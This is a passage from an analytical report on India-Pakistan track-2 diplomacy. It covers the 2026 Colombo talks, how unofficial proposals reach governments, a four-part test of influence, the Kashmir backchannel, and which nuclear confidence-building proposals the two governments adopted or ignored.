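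Misri's statement is poor evidence either way, because he had reason to make it whether or not officials were listening. The anonymous participants also have an interest, because a dialogue looks more worthwhile if officials want to hear about it. The briefings probably happen, since they require almost nothing from the government, and Rohinee Singh writes in *India-Pakistan crisis deepened by lack of informal diplomacy* (2025) that governments often use feedback from track 2 in making policy. The briefings would show that officials heard what the Pakistanis said, but not that they changed policy.

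Denial mainly lets India learn what the Pakistan Army is thinking without giving up its public position that terrorism and talks cannot go together. It also guards against a misunderstanding, since Pakistan could easily mistake Indian participants such as a former army chief and a former general secretary of the ruling party for envoys. The government also faced pressure at home. In May 2026 Dattatreya Hosabale, general secretary of the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the BJP's parent organisation, had said that doors for engagement should remain open, and some Indians took the Colombo reports as a sign that the government agreed.

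The government also keeps the option of opening dialogue with Pakistan later. A Washington-based academic told Al Jazeera that calls for dialogue from the RSS and former military leaders give the BJP political cover to present a later opening as a response to society instead of a concession to Pakistan. The BJP can do this only if the government hasn't already taken responsibility for the talks.

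Denial has drawbacks, though. Kashmir Times' *India–Pakistan Track II must also include Afghanistan and China* argues that, without official support, these exchanges lack the institutional backing to produce results. Denial may also deter well-connected people, since a politician who has had to explain a trip to Colombo in a national newspaper might well decline the next invitation.

### The case against the participants

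Some Indian critics think that the meetings mainly serve Pakistan. *India-Pakistan Track 2 talks is a propaganda of Pakistan* (July 2026), an article in Organiser, a weekly close to the RSS, called them a disinformation campaign that Pakistan had designed and Western think tanks had funded to erode India's red lines on terrorism. The funding claim is mostly wrong, since think tanks usually organise these dialogues with money from governments and foundations. The claim about Pakistan's messaging is more plausible. If the army does choose Pakistan's delegates and their messages, the Indian participants are hearing a line that is at least partly prepared.

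The Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarised a discussion of Operation Sindoor in which participants raised a milder version of this worry. They said that Pakistan had invested significantly in Western think tanks and media, and concluded that India should step up its own efforts, which is an argument for taking part.

Secrecy counts against the propaganda theory, because a meeting that stays out of the newspapers for nine months can persuade few people. News of the Colombo meeting did leak within days, but it isn't clear who leaked it. There is also little sign that the Indians were won over. Madhav says that Pakistanis at these conferences always seem eager for formal engagement and that the Indian side always firmly refuses. A retired diplomat who had attended earlier rounds told Yousaf that some Indian participants leaned towards dialogue, but that the general assessment was that the Modi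 government wasn't ready to move. If both are right, the meetings have at least given Pakistan an accurate picture of Indian policy.

Indian participants attract almost the opposite complaint, that they have drifted too far from their government. In the Open magazine article on closed channels, Singh refers to a class of retired diplomats and officials who want engagement with Pakistan "at any cost". Madhav fits that description poorly, because he says India's message in Colombo, as elsewhere, was that talks and terrorism can't go together.

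Another criticism, which has some merit, is that the same ageing circle keeps meeting. Rehman's institute was hosting the Chaophraya Dialogue by January 2011, and she was in Colombo 15 years later. Many of the Copenhagen group were already retired in 2010. In the Pakistan Monthly Review (2026), Rita Manchanda, who co-chairs the Pakistan-India People's Forum for Peace and Democracy, contrasts meetings of "influential former diplomats and military men" with her own movement. Hundreds of people, including farmers, fishers, lawyers and students, attended the national convention of the forum's Indian chapter in April 2026, the chapter's first in eight years. The Pakistanis appeared by video because of visa restrictions.

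The circle does take in new people. Naravane retired only in 2022, so his knowledge of how the Indian army works is recent. Jacob, an assistant professor when he went to Copenhagen, later founded CSDR, which now co-hosts the Chao Track. Organisers of a dialogue on nuclear risk also have good reason to prefer former commanders to a cross-section of the public, since few other people know how a crisis looks from inside a headquarters. Manchanda told The Wire that her forum was trying to bring in a new generation through discussions of culture, politics and people's concerns. Such discussions might build support for peace, but they would do little to help two nuclear commands avoid misreading each other.

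For military AI, the lack of technical expertise is probably a bigger problem than the participants' age. The Copenhagen meeting on nuclear weapons included at least one physicist. None of the six Colombo participants NDTV named is a technologist, and a retired general may know very little about how a targeting or decision-support system fails. Organisers who want to discuss AI seriously will have to invite engineers, most of whom have no contacts in the ministries.

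### How Chinese participants differ

The Chinese state employs many of the people who represent China in unofficial talks. Some work at the China Institute of International Studies, which belongs to the foreign ministry, or at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has ties to the Ministry of State Security. Others are serving officers at the Academy of Military Sciences, part of the armed forces. India and Pakistan also have state-backed institutes, such as IDSA, which India's defence ministry funds, but organisers there can also turn to retired people and private bodies such as CSDR and the Jinnah Institute. China has few comparable private bodies, and most of its university scholars work for public universities.

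The line between track 2 and track 1.5 therefore blurs whenever Chinese participants attend. Chinese researchers can speak in a personal capacity, but they usually report to a state employer and have careers to protect. Indian participants can reasonably expect their remarks to reach Beijing. They can be less sure that a Chinese colleague who suggests something new is speaking only for themselves, or that one who repeats the official position privately believes it.

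Indian critics of talks with Pakistan don't necessarily object to this arrangement. Raksha Anirveda's *Track dialogue India should avoid talks with Pakistan* (2026) describes track 2 with China as a regular feature involving retired officers, diplomats and think-tank analysts. It says that backchannel talks helped restore confidence along the disputed border with China but expresses doubt that they would do the same with Pakistan. But backchannel talks are official, so any success they had with China doesn't show that the unofficial meetings worked.

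## How ideas from unofficial talks reach governments, and how to tell whether they did

South Asian governments have no set procedure for receiving ideas from track-2 meetings. Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a study for the American research organisation RAND that compared the region with the Middle East, found only informal, ad hoc contacts between participants and officials. Whether a proposal reaches anyone who can act on it therefore depends largely on whom the participants know.

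### Theories of transfer

Much of the theory comes from Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist who ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians for more than 20 years. In what he called a problem-solving workshop, politically influential people from both sides of a conflict talk in private, guided by social scientists. The participants try to understand how the other side sees the conflict, then look for solutions both sides could accept. The ultimate aim is for them to bring what they learn into political debate and decision-making at home.

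Kelman and Cohen, in *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, warn that the conditions that change participants' minds may conflict with the conditions for passing the change on to policy-makers. Confidentiality, for example, makes it easier for a retired general to reconsider the other side's motives, but it also stops him from telling former colleagues what persuaded him. If he comes home sounding too sympathetic to the other side, they may stop listening to him. Demirdöğen, in *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution*, credits Kelman's workshops with influencing the contacts that prepared the way for the Oslo agreement between Israel and the Palestinians. This claim is about how negotiations got started, so it leaves open how much of the agreement itself came from the workshops.

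Kaye's RAND study divides the process into three stages, which need not happen in order. In "socialization", a small elite, including military officers, learns new concepts and starts to think differently about cooperation. In "filtering", the ideas spread to parliaments, the media and citizens' groups. In "policy adjustment", governments change their doctrines or sign agreements. Filtering was often the weakest stage. About 750 people, some 200 of them from the military, took part in Middle Eastern dialogues in the 1990s, but the ideas hardly spread beyond them, partly because advocating cooperation with Israel was dangerous. Ideas from South Asian dialogues spread further, perhaps because the public there was more open to reconciliation. Kaye found no extensive shift in security policy in either region, though she gives smaller examples of influence, such as a track-2 proposal for a gas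 pipeline from Iran to Pakistan and India that moved into official talks.

Peter Jones, who leads the Ottawa Dialogue, argues in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that track 2 is more a matter of practice than theory because it involves working with people, who are idiosyncratic. He says measuring results is particularly difficult.

### Four routes into government

The most direct route is a conversation with an official. Many members of the Ottawa Dialogue are former officials whose successors still listen to them, and Jones told the University of Ottawa that "we try to feed our ideas into the process quietly". The official has to be responsible for the subject and willing to listen, and the participant has to report accurately, which is hard. Happymon Jacob's *Toward a Kashmir Endgame* (USIP, 2020) describes track-2 meetings held after India revoked the special status of Jammu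 and Kashmir in August 2019. Former Pakistani army officers insisted that there could be no talks until India reversed the decision, while some former diplomats hinted that talks could resume once Kashmir was calm. An Indian participant who had spoken only with the diplomats would have given New Delhi too hopeful a picture. Briefings also convey news about the other side more easily than proposals, since an official can use the news without changing any policy. The reported briefings of Indian officials since 2025 seem to have mostly conveyed such news.

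Participants sometimes return to office. Kaye mentions an unnamed Pakistani general who had attended several dialogues, written a book favouring cooperative security and become ambassador to the United States. This was probably Mahmud Durrani, a retired major general. According to *The Back Channel* (Coll 2009), Durrani held that post under President Pervez Musharraf and later became national security adviser. In October 2008 he went to New Delhi, where Indian officers showed him charts of ceasefire violations and militant infiltration in Kashmir. He thought the charts "a bit one-sided", but on his return he asked Pakistani commanders to explain the violations. In January 2009 he lost his job after making public statements that many in Pakistan considered too accommodating of India. A participant's appointment therefore matters only if the post carries real authority over the subject, and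 a national security adviser in Islamabad had little over the army. Organisers also can't predict who will hold office in ten years, which is one reason Kaye advises them to invite people who start out hostile.

Some groups hand officials a paper. Officials can then read the proposal as it was written, and outsiders may be able to compare the dated text with later policy. The paper can only have an effect if it arrives while the decision is still open and is specific enough to use. Officials can also file it and forget it. Even the records of official talks can disappear. Jacob reports that the party that replaced Musharraf in power claimed there was no paper trail of his secret negotiations with India.

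Ideas can also reach governments through public debate. Klotz's *India, Pakistan, and Nuclear Confidence Building* lists articles and editorials, alongside private recommendations, as ways for participants to use what they have discussed. Publicity can reach officials whom no participant knows, but people have to see the idea as serving their own country. Kaye found suspicion across South Asia of confidence-building measures, which were seen as a foreign import. Publicity also gives opponents time to organise before any minister has considered the proposal. Global Brief suggests that track 2 often matters as much for showing that new approaches are possible as for any specific proposal. That is plausible, but this kind of influence is rarely documented.

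### Why influence is hard to show

Besides keeping talks confidential, officials have reasons to deny a connection to them. Shultz, in *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, recalls that, as Secretary of State, he more than once had his department tell a foreign government "in no uncertain terms" that the United States had nothing to do with a track-2 initiative. Someone in the department could still have used the participants' ideas later. Officials may also present an idea as their own. In one case Kaye describes, Indian policy-makers who had attended track-2 workshops presented outsiders' proposals as an Indian initiative for monitoring confidence-building measures. Participants and organisers, by contrast, are tempted to overstate their influence because they need to show funders results.

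The same idea can also arise independently. Two neighbours have a limited number of ways to settle a long-standing dispute, and people who have never met may well come up with the same one. Sometimes the idea passes from government to the unofficial talks, as when a retired diplomat tells a track-2 meeting something the ministry was already considering.

### A test with four parts

Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

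- Timing: did the idea circulate unofficially before the government took it up?
- Access: did it reach an official who could act on it?
- Likeness: do the two versions share wording or details that can't easily be found elsewhere?
- Testimony: has an official who was involved said that the idea came from the unofficial talks?

| Parts met | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Timing only | Very weak, since most policies have some earlier advocate |
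| Timing and access | Weak: officials could have used the idea, but nothing indicates that they did |
| Timing and likeness | Moderate if the shared details are unusual, weak if they are obvious |
| Timing, access and likeness | Fairly strong if the shared details are unusual; otherwise both sides may have drawn on a common source |
| All four | Strong, especially if the official gains nothing by sharing the credit |

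If an idea predates the meeting, the meeting can't have originated it, though it may have kept it alive. A lack of testimony is much weaker evidence against the meeting's influence, because officials often have reason to keep quiet.

### The Kashmir Study Group and the backchannel

The secret official talks over Kashmir between 2004 and 2007 are a good test case, because a detailed unofficial plan had existed in writing since 1998. In this backchannel, Satinder Lambah reported directly to India's Prime Minister Manmohan Singh, and Tariq Aziz to Pakistan's President Musharraf. Coll counts about two dozen sessions between the two sides' envoys, in hotels in cities such as Bangkok, Dubai and London.

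They worked from what became known as Musharraf's four-point formula: self-governance for Kashmir, withdrawal of troops, free movement across the Line of Control that divides the territory, and a joint body of Indians, Pakistanis and Kashmiris to manage common concerns. According to USIP, the two sides had exchanged unsigned "non-papers" by late 2006 and were preparing to sign a deal in mid-2007. Then Musharraf dismissed Pakistan's chief justice, lawyers' protests weakened him, and Pakistan asked for a delay. He resigned in August 2008, and the Mumbai attack followed in November.

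Jacob wrote in 2020 that nobody in Pakistan had tried to revive the deal. But *The Kashmir Back Channel*, a case study from the Institute for the Study of Diplomacy, says that successive Pakistani governments tried to continue the talks. Coll's reporting supports the case study. He found that Musharraf's successor, Asif Zardari, had privately told Indian officials he wanted to resume the talks.

Farooq Kathwari, a Kashmir-born American businessman, founded the Kashmir Study Group in 1996 with about two dozen scholars, former diplomats and politicians. The US-based group consulted people from India and Pakistan but was not itself a dialogue between the two countries. In *Kashmir*, Kathwari (2002) presented the group's plan at a Pugwash workshop in Geneva. Under the plan, part of the former princely state would become "a sovereign entity without international personality", free of troops, with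 open access to India and Pakistan. It would make its own laws on everything except defence and foreign affairs. The inhabitants' wishes, established under international supervision, would determine its boundaries. The Line of Control would stay until both countries agreed to change it.

The plan came out in 1998, early enough to have influenced Musharraf's formula, which Lambah dates to statements between 2001 and 2006. But the ideas could also have come from elsewhere. The South Asia Terrorism Portal, which opposed concessions, wrote that Musharraf's proposals "build on or echo" several plans already in circulation, including the group's. Singh also told a journalist in May 2004, just after taking office, that "we need soft borders", according to Frontline's *A step closer to consensus*.

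Access to officials looks good too, although most of the evidence comes from Kathwari. At a meeting recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will South Asia Ever See Peace?*, he said that the Indian government invited him in the 1990s to see what could be done, that he met Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto in Pakistan, and that he was encouraged to proceed. In 2002 he said that officials in both countries had received the plan and that he had met their leaders. He didn't name the leaders, so it isn't certain that Musharraf was one of them.

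The two plans are only partly alike. Both would have removed troops, given Kashmiris self-government and allowed freer movement while leaving the Line of Control in place, but these are fairly obvious elements of any settlement that doesn't move the line. The formula lacks the unusual parts of the group's plan, such as the semi-sovereign entity and its international guarantees. Outlook India's *Invitation To A Peace Trade* quotes Khurshid Kasuri, then Pakistan's foreign minister, as saying that the two leaders had ruled out both independence and new borders. The formula's joint body is not among the group's main recommendations.

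The resemblance is closer to the options that Musharraf first floated in October 2004, when he proposed identifying seven regions, demilitarising them and changing their status. Frontline's *A communal scheme* (2004), a hostile article published a few weeks later, traced these options to the group. Its best evidence was that both Musharraf and the group had considered a special status for the Kashmir Valley, which the article interpreted as shared Indian and Pakistani rights. It also matched Musharraf's seven regions to a later report by the group, but that report contained seven alternative versions of the plan, not seven regions. By May 2005 Musharraf had accepted that boundaries could not change and had ruled out dividing the territory by religion, so he dropped much of what resembled the group's plan early in the negotiations.

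Officials gave other explanations. In *When Pakistan Was Keen On A Kashmir Solution*, an extract from his memoir, Lambah (2023) attributes Musharraf's change of mind to the failure of the 1999 Kargil war, American persuasion and Musharraf's concern for his legacy. Lambah credits Singh with the idea of economic integration through soft borders, and doesn't mention the group there. In May 2007 Musharraf said the solution was moving along lines he had proposed himself, according to Frontline's *Agenda for Kashmir*. He had good reason not to credit a group in New York, since a militant organisation had already accused him of forcing through "an American solution".

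The group's plan may also have reached Musharraf indirectly, through Kashmiri leaders who had received it. Dawn's *Options first revealed to Mirwaiz* (2004) carried a report that Musharraf had shared his ideas with the Kashmiri separatist leader Mirwaiz Umar Farooq before announcing them. Kashmiri leaders could have passed on parts of the plan, but nobody has shown that they did. The group plausibly influenced the options of October 2004, but the evidence that it shaped the four points the envoys later negotiated is weak.

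### What counts as success

After the Ottawa Dialogue met in Copenhagen in June 2010, Jones told Rediff that he judged effectiveness by "developing ideas and transferring them to the government", a more modest measure than whether a government changed its position. The organisers could not control what governments did with the ideas afterwards.

This measure is too easy to meet. A competent group of retired diplomats can nearly always agree on something and get it to a ministry, so a series of talks would count as a success even if governments ignored every proposal. Kaye's view that influence takes a long time creates a similar problem, because supporters can answer any lack of results by saying it is too early to judge.

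In Jones's defence, it is reasonable to judge organisers by what they control, and delivery can fail if participants agree on nothing or brief someone with no influence. Kaye found cases in which participants came away with a worse opinion of the other side. Jones also gave Rediff two measures that a dialogue can clearly fail: whether governments adopt some of the ideas, and whether the two sides are talking about further CBMs and nuclear restraint.

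Adoption of a dialogue's ideas is a better measure of its influence than the resumption of official talks, because governments resume talks for many reasons. In July 2011, the Indian and Pakistani foreign ministers reportedly agreed to restart official discussions on nuclear and conventional CBMs. The Ottawa Dialogue met that December, two weeks before the first official session, and Klotz thought the timing might be "especially fortuitous". Jones could count the official session as a sign of success, but the ministers had agreed to it five months before the December meeting, and there is no public evidence that earlier Ottawa meetings had persuaded them.

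A funder could ask organisers to say in confidence, before a meeting, which officials they hope to reach and when they expect a response, and to record afterwards who received each proposal. This would provide evidence that the proposals had reached officials, which outsiders usually lack when they try to trace nuclear proposals, though it wouldn't prove that a government had changed its mind.

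## Nuclear proposals from India-Pakistan dialogues and what the governments did with them

India and Pakistan have a handful of official agreements meant to keep a crisis or an accident from turning into nuclear war, and the newest is from 2007. Since then, retired officials, officers and scholars from both countries have sent their governments dozens of proposals. The governments have not turned any of them into a new nuclear agreement.

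### The official agreements

India and Pakistan signed their oldest nuclear agreement, which bans attacks on each other's nuclear installations, on 31 December 1988. Pakistan in particular had feared a surprise attack. Every 1 January the two governments exchange lists of the latitude and longitude of the sites it covers. The lists leave out newly built facilities, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), a memo from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The agreement is also vague about what counts as an attack, which is one reason some analysts want to extend it to cyber operations.

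In February 1999, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan met in Lahore, nine months after both countries tested nuclear weapons. They promised to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear use and to "discuss concepts and doctrines" so as to build confidence (quoted in Klotz). A memorandum set out measures for officials to negotiate. The Kargil war broke out within months and a long military standoff followed in 2001–02, so serious negotiations did not begin until 2004. These produced three measures in four years.

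| Measure | Date | Main duty | During and after the May 2025 conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline between directors-general of military operations (DGMOs) | After the 1971 war | Direct contact between the two army headquarters | Carried the ceasefire call of 10 May 2025 |
| Ban on attacking nuclear installations | Signed 1988, in force 1991 | Do no damage to listed sites; exchange lists every 1 January | Lists exchanged on 1 January 2026 |
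| Lahore memorandum | 1999 | Discuss doctrines and negotiate nuclear CBMs | No known official nuclear talks since December 2012 |
| Hotline between foreign secretaries | 2004 | Urgent contact to prevent misunderstandings | No known use |
| Advance notice of ballistic missile tests | 2005 | At least three days' notice before a five-day launch window | Unclear |
| Agreement on nuclear weapons accidents | 2007 | Tell the other side at once about an accident that could spread fallout or risk war | Untested, since there has been no known accident |

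The DGMO hotline mattered most in May 2025. On 10 May India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced that Pakistan's DGMO had called his Indian counterpart that afternoon and that the two had agreed to stop firing. General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, has since said that India kept Pakistan waiting to achieve its military objectives first, according to Hindustan Times' *Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting* (2026). The hotline therefore helped end the fighting only once both sides wanted a ceasefire.

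As far as the Stimson Center could establish in 2024, nobody had used the foreign secretaries' hotline in any crisis. When India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022, the Indian foreign secretary did not call his counterpart. The memo argues that the accident also showed the need to add cruise missiles to the 2005 agreement, which covers only ballistic ones. That change seems less useful than a phone call would have been, because the agreement requires three days' notice, which nobody can give of an accidental launch.

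Compliance with the 2005 agreement is patchy too. India gave Pakistan no notice of a submarine-launched missile test in 2016, and neither country notifies the other of short-range missile tests. Pakistan tested missiles three times in quick succession during the standoff of 2001–02, but both countries then avoided testing missiles in a crisis for years, including after the Mumbai attack of 2008 and during the Balakot crisis of 2019. That restraint ended on 3 May 2025, between the Pahalgam attack and India's strikes, when Pakistan's military announced that it had fired an Abdali short-range ballistic missile.

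Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) confirmed on 1 January 2026 that the exchange of lists had continued after the conflict. The 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). This is reassuring, but handing over a nearly unchanged list requires very little of a government.

### What the unofficial groups proposed

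Many of the proposals go back at least to two workshops that the Stimson Center held in 2002 and 2003. Michael Krepon, its co-founder, recalls that most of the Indian and Pakistani participants had held senior government or military posts, and that both governments approved the talks. In 2002, with the two armies still mobilised, participants agreed on 37 items of work for their governments. The following year they worked through two scenarios, a terrorist attack with a radioactive "dirty" bomb and one with a crude nuclear device. They then chose measures that governments could carry out soon, including national risk reduction centres, missile-related confidence-building measures and talks on the meaning of key strategic terms.

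A risk reduction centre is a permanently staffed office that passes notifications and queries to its counterpart in the other country, as American and Soviet centres began to do in the 1980s. In a 2004 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank, a group of senior Indians, Pakistanis and Americans proposed that India and Pakistan set up such centres to complement their existing hotlines. Shared terminology would also be useful, because the two sides can easily misunderstand each other, as the argument over whether Pakistan's Nasr missile is a "tactical nuclear weapon" shows.

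The Ottawa Dialogue took up the subject in Copenhagen in June 2010. Oneindia's *University of Ottawa organises Indo-Pak nuke ties discussion* lists the five measures on which its members agreed:

- a lexicon of nuclear terms acceptable to both countries
- the lowest possible alert level for all nuclear weapons in peacetime
- nuclear risk reduction centres, at first to handle notifications under existing agreements
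- official talks on how new technologies affect strategic stability
- cruise missiles in the agreement on advance notice of tests

Krepon called the announced list "indistinguishable" from the ones his workshops had compiled eight years earlier, and he was clearly right about the lexicon, the centres and the missile measures.

A year later, on 6–8 July 2011, the group met at Stanford and adopted a much bolder list of 25 measures. The Ottawa Dialogue's *Nuclear Confidence-building in South Asia* (2011) sets them out in full. Members proposed that neither country test missiles during periods of tension, that both keep warheads separate from missiles, and that officials hold regular discussions on doctrine. They also proposed that both countries forgo tactical nuclear weapons and missiles with multiple warheads, retire their shortest-range missiles (Pakistan's Hatf 1 and India's Prithvi 1),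 and limit the next shortest, the Hatf 2 and Prithvi 2, to conventional warheads. The Hatf 2 is also called the Abdali, and is the missile that Pakistan fired in May 2025.

This list is more impressive because two retired Pakistani army officers attended the Palo Alto meeting, whereas no retired army officers had attended in Copenhagen. One of the two, Feroz Khan, had been director of arms control at the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. But the members added that nuclear measures couldn't succeed without conventional military restraint and a better overall relationship between the two countries.

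The group returned to Copenhagen in 2012. According to the University of Ottawa's *Ottawa Dialogue makes further recommendations on India-Pakistan nuclear agreements* (2012), its members made new recommendations on nuclear weapons, the safe running of power plants and the handling of accidents for the next round of official talks. In October 2013 the group agreed on "Elements of Strategic Stability in South Asia", which the University of Ottawa's *India–Pakistan experts agree on steps to lower nuclear tension* (2013) describes as steps to reduce nuclear tension and achieve "stabilizing reductions". By then the two governments were no longer holding official nuclear talks that could consider these steps. In January 2015, retired intelligence officials in another strand of the dialogue produced a paper on cooperation against terrorism.

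The Siachen proposal came from the strand on conventional forces, co-chaired by Jehangir Karamat, a former Pakistani army chief, and Shashi Tyagi, a retired Indian air chief. Its members met in Lahore in September 2012 and agreed on a plan to demilitarise the glacier. The two armies would have jointly recorded their positions before withdrawing. This was meant to address India's fear that Pakistan would later deny where Indian troops had been, or occupy the heights they had left.

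The Atlantic Council's *India-Pakistan Military CBMs project*, the report that the group adopted in Lahore, covers much more than Siachen. Members wanted the two militaries to meet regularly to discuss their doctrines. They also proposed that diplomats from both sides should meet at the start of any crisis, and that neither side should take military action during those meetings. They agreed that Track 2 should "push ahead" of official talks and develop ideas that officials could not yet discuss.

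### What happened in the official talks

The expert talks of 27–28 December 2012 in New Delhi are the best check on whether the unofficial groups influenced the governments, since they were the last official nuclear talks and the groups had delivered most of their proposals by then. The dates offer little evidence that the groups brought the talks about. India's Ministry of External Affairs told parliament that the foreign secretaries decided on 4–5 July to hold separate expert meetings on nuclear and conventional CBMs. On 8 September the foreign ministers scheduled those meetings for the second half of December, according to the joint statement published by Outlook India (2012). The Lahore group met two weeks later. The Ottawa Dialogue had announced its Copenhagen recommendations on 25 June, just before the foreign secretaries met, but the governments had held the same kind of talks in December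 2011 and another round was the obvious next step.

The talks also took little from the proposals. The joint statement called the atmosphere "cordial and constructive", but The Sunday Guardian (2013), whose account gives Pakistan's reasoning more fully than India's, concluded that the round "produced nothing". The most productive discussion was about the 2003 ceasefire on the Line of Control, and both delegations agreed to check violations. India did not agree to Pakistan's request for advance notice of smaller military exercises near the border, and Pakistan put off India's proposal for visits between defence institutions.

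The December 2011 round had achieved slightly more, as the delegations agreed to recommend a five-year extension of the 2007 accident agreement (The News, *India rejects Pak proposals on nuclear restraint*, 2011). The extension began in February 2012, and the governments extended the agreement again in 2017. The Stimson Center still listed it among existing agreements in 2024, so they presumably extended it in 2022 too. Neither the Copenhagen statement of 2010 nor the Palo Alto list includes this extension, so the one concrete nuclear result of those years was something the governments were already doing.

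| Proposal | Unofficial meetings that made it | What the governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-related CBMs | Stimson workshop, 2003 | Adopted advance notice of ballistic tests in 2005, which they had planned since 1999 |
| A new crisis communication channel | Stimson workshops; CSIS group, 2004 | Adopted a foreign secretaries' hotline in 2004 |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres | Stimson; CSIS; Copenhagen, 2010; Palo Alto, 2011 | No agreement |
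| Shared lexicon | Stimson; Copenhagen; Palo Alto | Left it to unofficial talks |
| Advance notice of cruise missile tests | Copenhagen; Palo Alto; Lahore, 2012 | Discussed it officially, no agreement |
| Low alert, with warheads kept apart | Copenhagen; Palo Alto | No agreement |
| Regular talks on doctrine | Palo Alto; Lahore | India asked for them in 2012, no agreement |
| Talks on missile defence | Palo Alto | Pakistan proposed that neither side deploy it; India did not take this up |
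| No tactical nuclear weapons or multiple warheads | Palo Alto | Ignored it and developed both kinds of weapon |
| Exchanges on civil nuclear safety | Palo Alto; Copenhagen, 2012 | Pakistan proposed something similar in 2012; India declined |
| Agreement to prevent incidents at sea | Naval track-2 group | Exchanged views on the group's draft, then stalled |
| Demilitarising Siachen | Lahore | Had discussed the subject before; no agreement |
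| Extension of the 2007 accident agreement | None of the published Ottawa lists of 2010–11 | Renewed it in 2012 and 2017 |

### Whether any of it was influence

The governments adopted the missile and accident agreements between 2004 and 2007. Kulkarni, in *India-Pakistan Nuclear CBMs*, traces them to the Lahore memorandum of 1999, so the workshops of 2002 and 2003 can't have originated them. The workshops may have kept the ideas under discussion while official contact was broken, though no official seems to have said so.

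The table below applies the four-part test of influence to the likeliest successes.

| Possible success | Timing | Access | Wording | Testimony | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-notice (2005) and accident (2007) agreements | Fails: both go back to Lahore in 1999 | Likely | No distinctive match | None | Very weak |
| Foreign secretaries' hotline (2004) | Passes | Likely | Loose: the groups wanted staffed centres | None | Weak |
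| Return of expert talks (2011) | Passes: the Copenhagen statement urged it in 2010 | Likely | Generic | None | Weak |
| Pakistan's civil nuclear proposals (2011–12) | Probably passes | Likely | Fairly close | None | Moderate at best |
| Draft on incidents at sea | Passes for the text, fails for the idea | Yes, both governments received it | Officials worked from the draft itself | From retired officers only | Fairly strong for transfer; no adoption |
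| Siachen plan (2012) | Fails: official talks came first | Co-chairs undertook to deliver it | No official text to compare | None | None |

The naval draft is the best-documented case. The Lahore memorandum had called for an agreement to prevent dangerous encounters between warships, and a separate group of retired senior naval officers spent years writing one. According to the Atlantic Council, the group shared its text with both governments and the text "became the basis for an official exchange between them". The two sides had some observations on it, and then the process stalled. The draft probably came from the symposium series described in Dalhousie University's *Confidence and Cooperation in South Asian Waters* (2013), which held its tenth meeting in August 2013. The officers who described the exchange had an interest in making it seem important, but their claim is specific and either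 government could easily have denied it. An unofficial text can therefore reach official talks, but this one did not become an agreement, even with a mandate from two prime ministers and little at stake for nuclear doctrine.

The dialogues' influence on Pakistan's civil nuclear proposals is harder to judge. In 2012 Pakistan suggested exchanging information on nuclear safety and peaceful uses, and giving early notice of nuclear emergencies. A year earlier, the Palo Alto group, which included a former head of Pakistan's nuclear regulator, had recommended exchanges on accidents, regulation and power plant safety. Kulkarni also mentions a Pakistani proposal for joint work on nuclear techniques in agriculture. The Palo Alto list includes this too, and even mentions crops that tolerate drought and salt. That detail is unusual enough to suggest a connection, but the influence could have run either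 way, since Pakistani members may have brought their government's ideas to California. India replied that multilateral arrangements under the International Atomic Energy Agency were sufficient, so any influence was on what Pakistan proposed.

Some people took part in both official and unofficial talks, so ideas could pass between them. Tariq Osman Hyder led Pakistan's delegation at the official talks of June 2004, according to the joint statement in Outlook India, and later joined the Ottawa Dialogue. At the official talks of December 2011, India proposed an exchange of military bands, which privately amused Pakistani officials who spoke to The News. Nine months later, the Lahore report included visits by military bands among measures that the two sides had already proposed to each other. Anyone who saw only the report and a later agreement on military bands might well have credited the retired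 officers with the idea.

The two countries' defence secretaries discussed the Siachen glacier in Rawalpindi on 11–12 June 2012 and agreed to keep talking, according to the *Joint Statement* (2012) from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Lahore group announced its plan for the glacier almost four months later. Karamat and Tyagi promised to give the group's report to their governments, but neither government adopted the plan. It caused a public row in India, which probably made it less attractive to ministers.

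### What the talks did with doctrine

Each government has wanted to discuss what worries it about the other's posture. In December 2012, Indian officials pressed for the talks on doctrine that both countries had promised at Lahore. Pakistani officials preferred their proposed Strategic Restraint Regime, which would tie nuclear restraint to a balance of conventional forces and the settlement of disputes. India rejected the link between nuclear and conventional forces, as it had in 2011, before Pakistan had explained the details.

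No first use (NFU) came up in official talks in December 2011. Kulkarni lists it among the points at stalemate, along with India's wish for Pakistan to declare its doctrine and describe its command arrangements. Pakistan refused outright to declare a doctrine. Its reluctance makes sense, because Indian planners would know from a published threshold how far their army could advance before it risked a nuclear reply. India's threat of massive retaliation does not appear in the main published accounts of either round.

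Neither the Copenhagen statement of 2010 nor the Palo Alto list mentions no first use (NFU) or massive retaliation. Members at Palo Alto instead proposed assurances that neither country would plan a "bolt from the blue" nuclear attack. Pakistan could give that assurance and still threaten to use nuclear weapons against an invading army, since a nuclear attack after an invasion would hardly be unexpected. The proposal was a clever way to get some of what NFU offers, but it doesn't cover the most dangerous case, in which Pakistan responds to an invasion by using nuclear weapons first.

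The participants were much more direct about short-range weapons. Pakistan first tested the Nasr in April 2011, and less than three months later retired Pakistani officers and diplomats joined Indians in proposing that neither country deploy tactical nuclear weapons. This shows that track 2 participants can discuss doctrine, and even agree on a proposal contrary to the direction Pakistan was taking. Pakistan kept the Nasr. Both countries later tested missiles designed to carry multiple warheads, Pakistan in 2017 and India in 2024.

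Butcher's *Summary of the First Meeting of the Pugwash India-Pakistan Independent Commission* records similar ideas from a meeting in Islamabad two weeks before the 2010 Copenhagen round. Participants discussed being more open about doctrine, lowering alert levels and limiting short-range missiles, though some doubted that either country would eliminate the missiles. The summary is a rapporteur's personal account of a meeting that did not seek consensus, so it doesn't show how many of the 21 Indians and Pakistanis supported these ideas.

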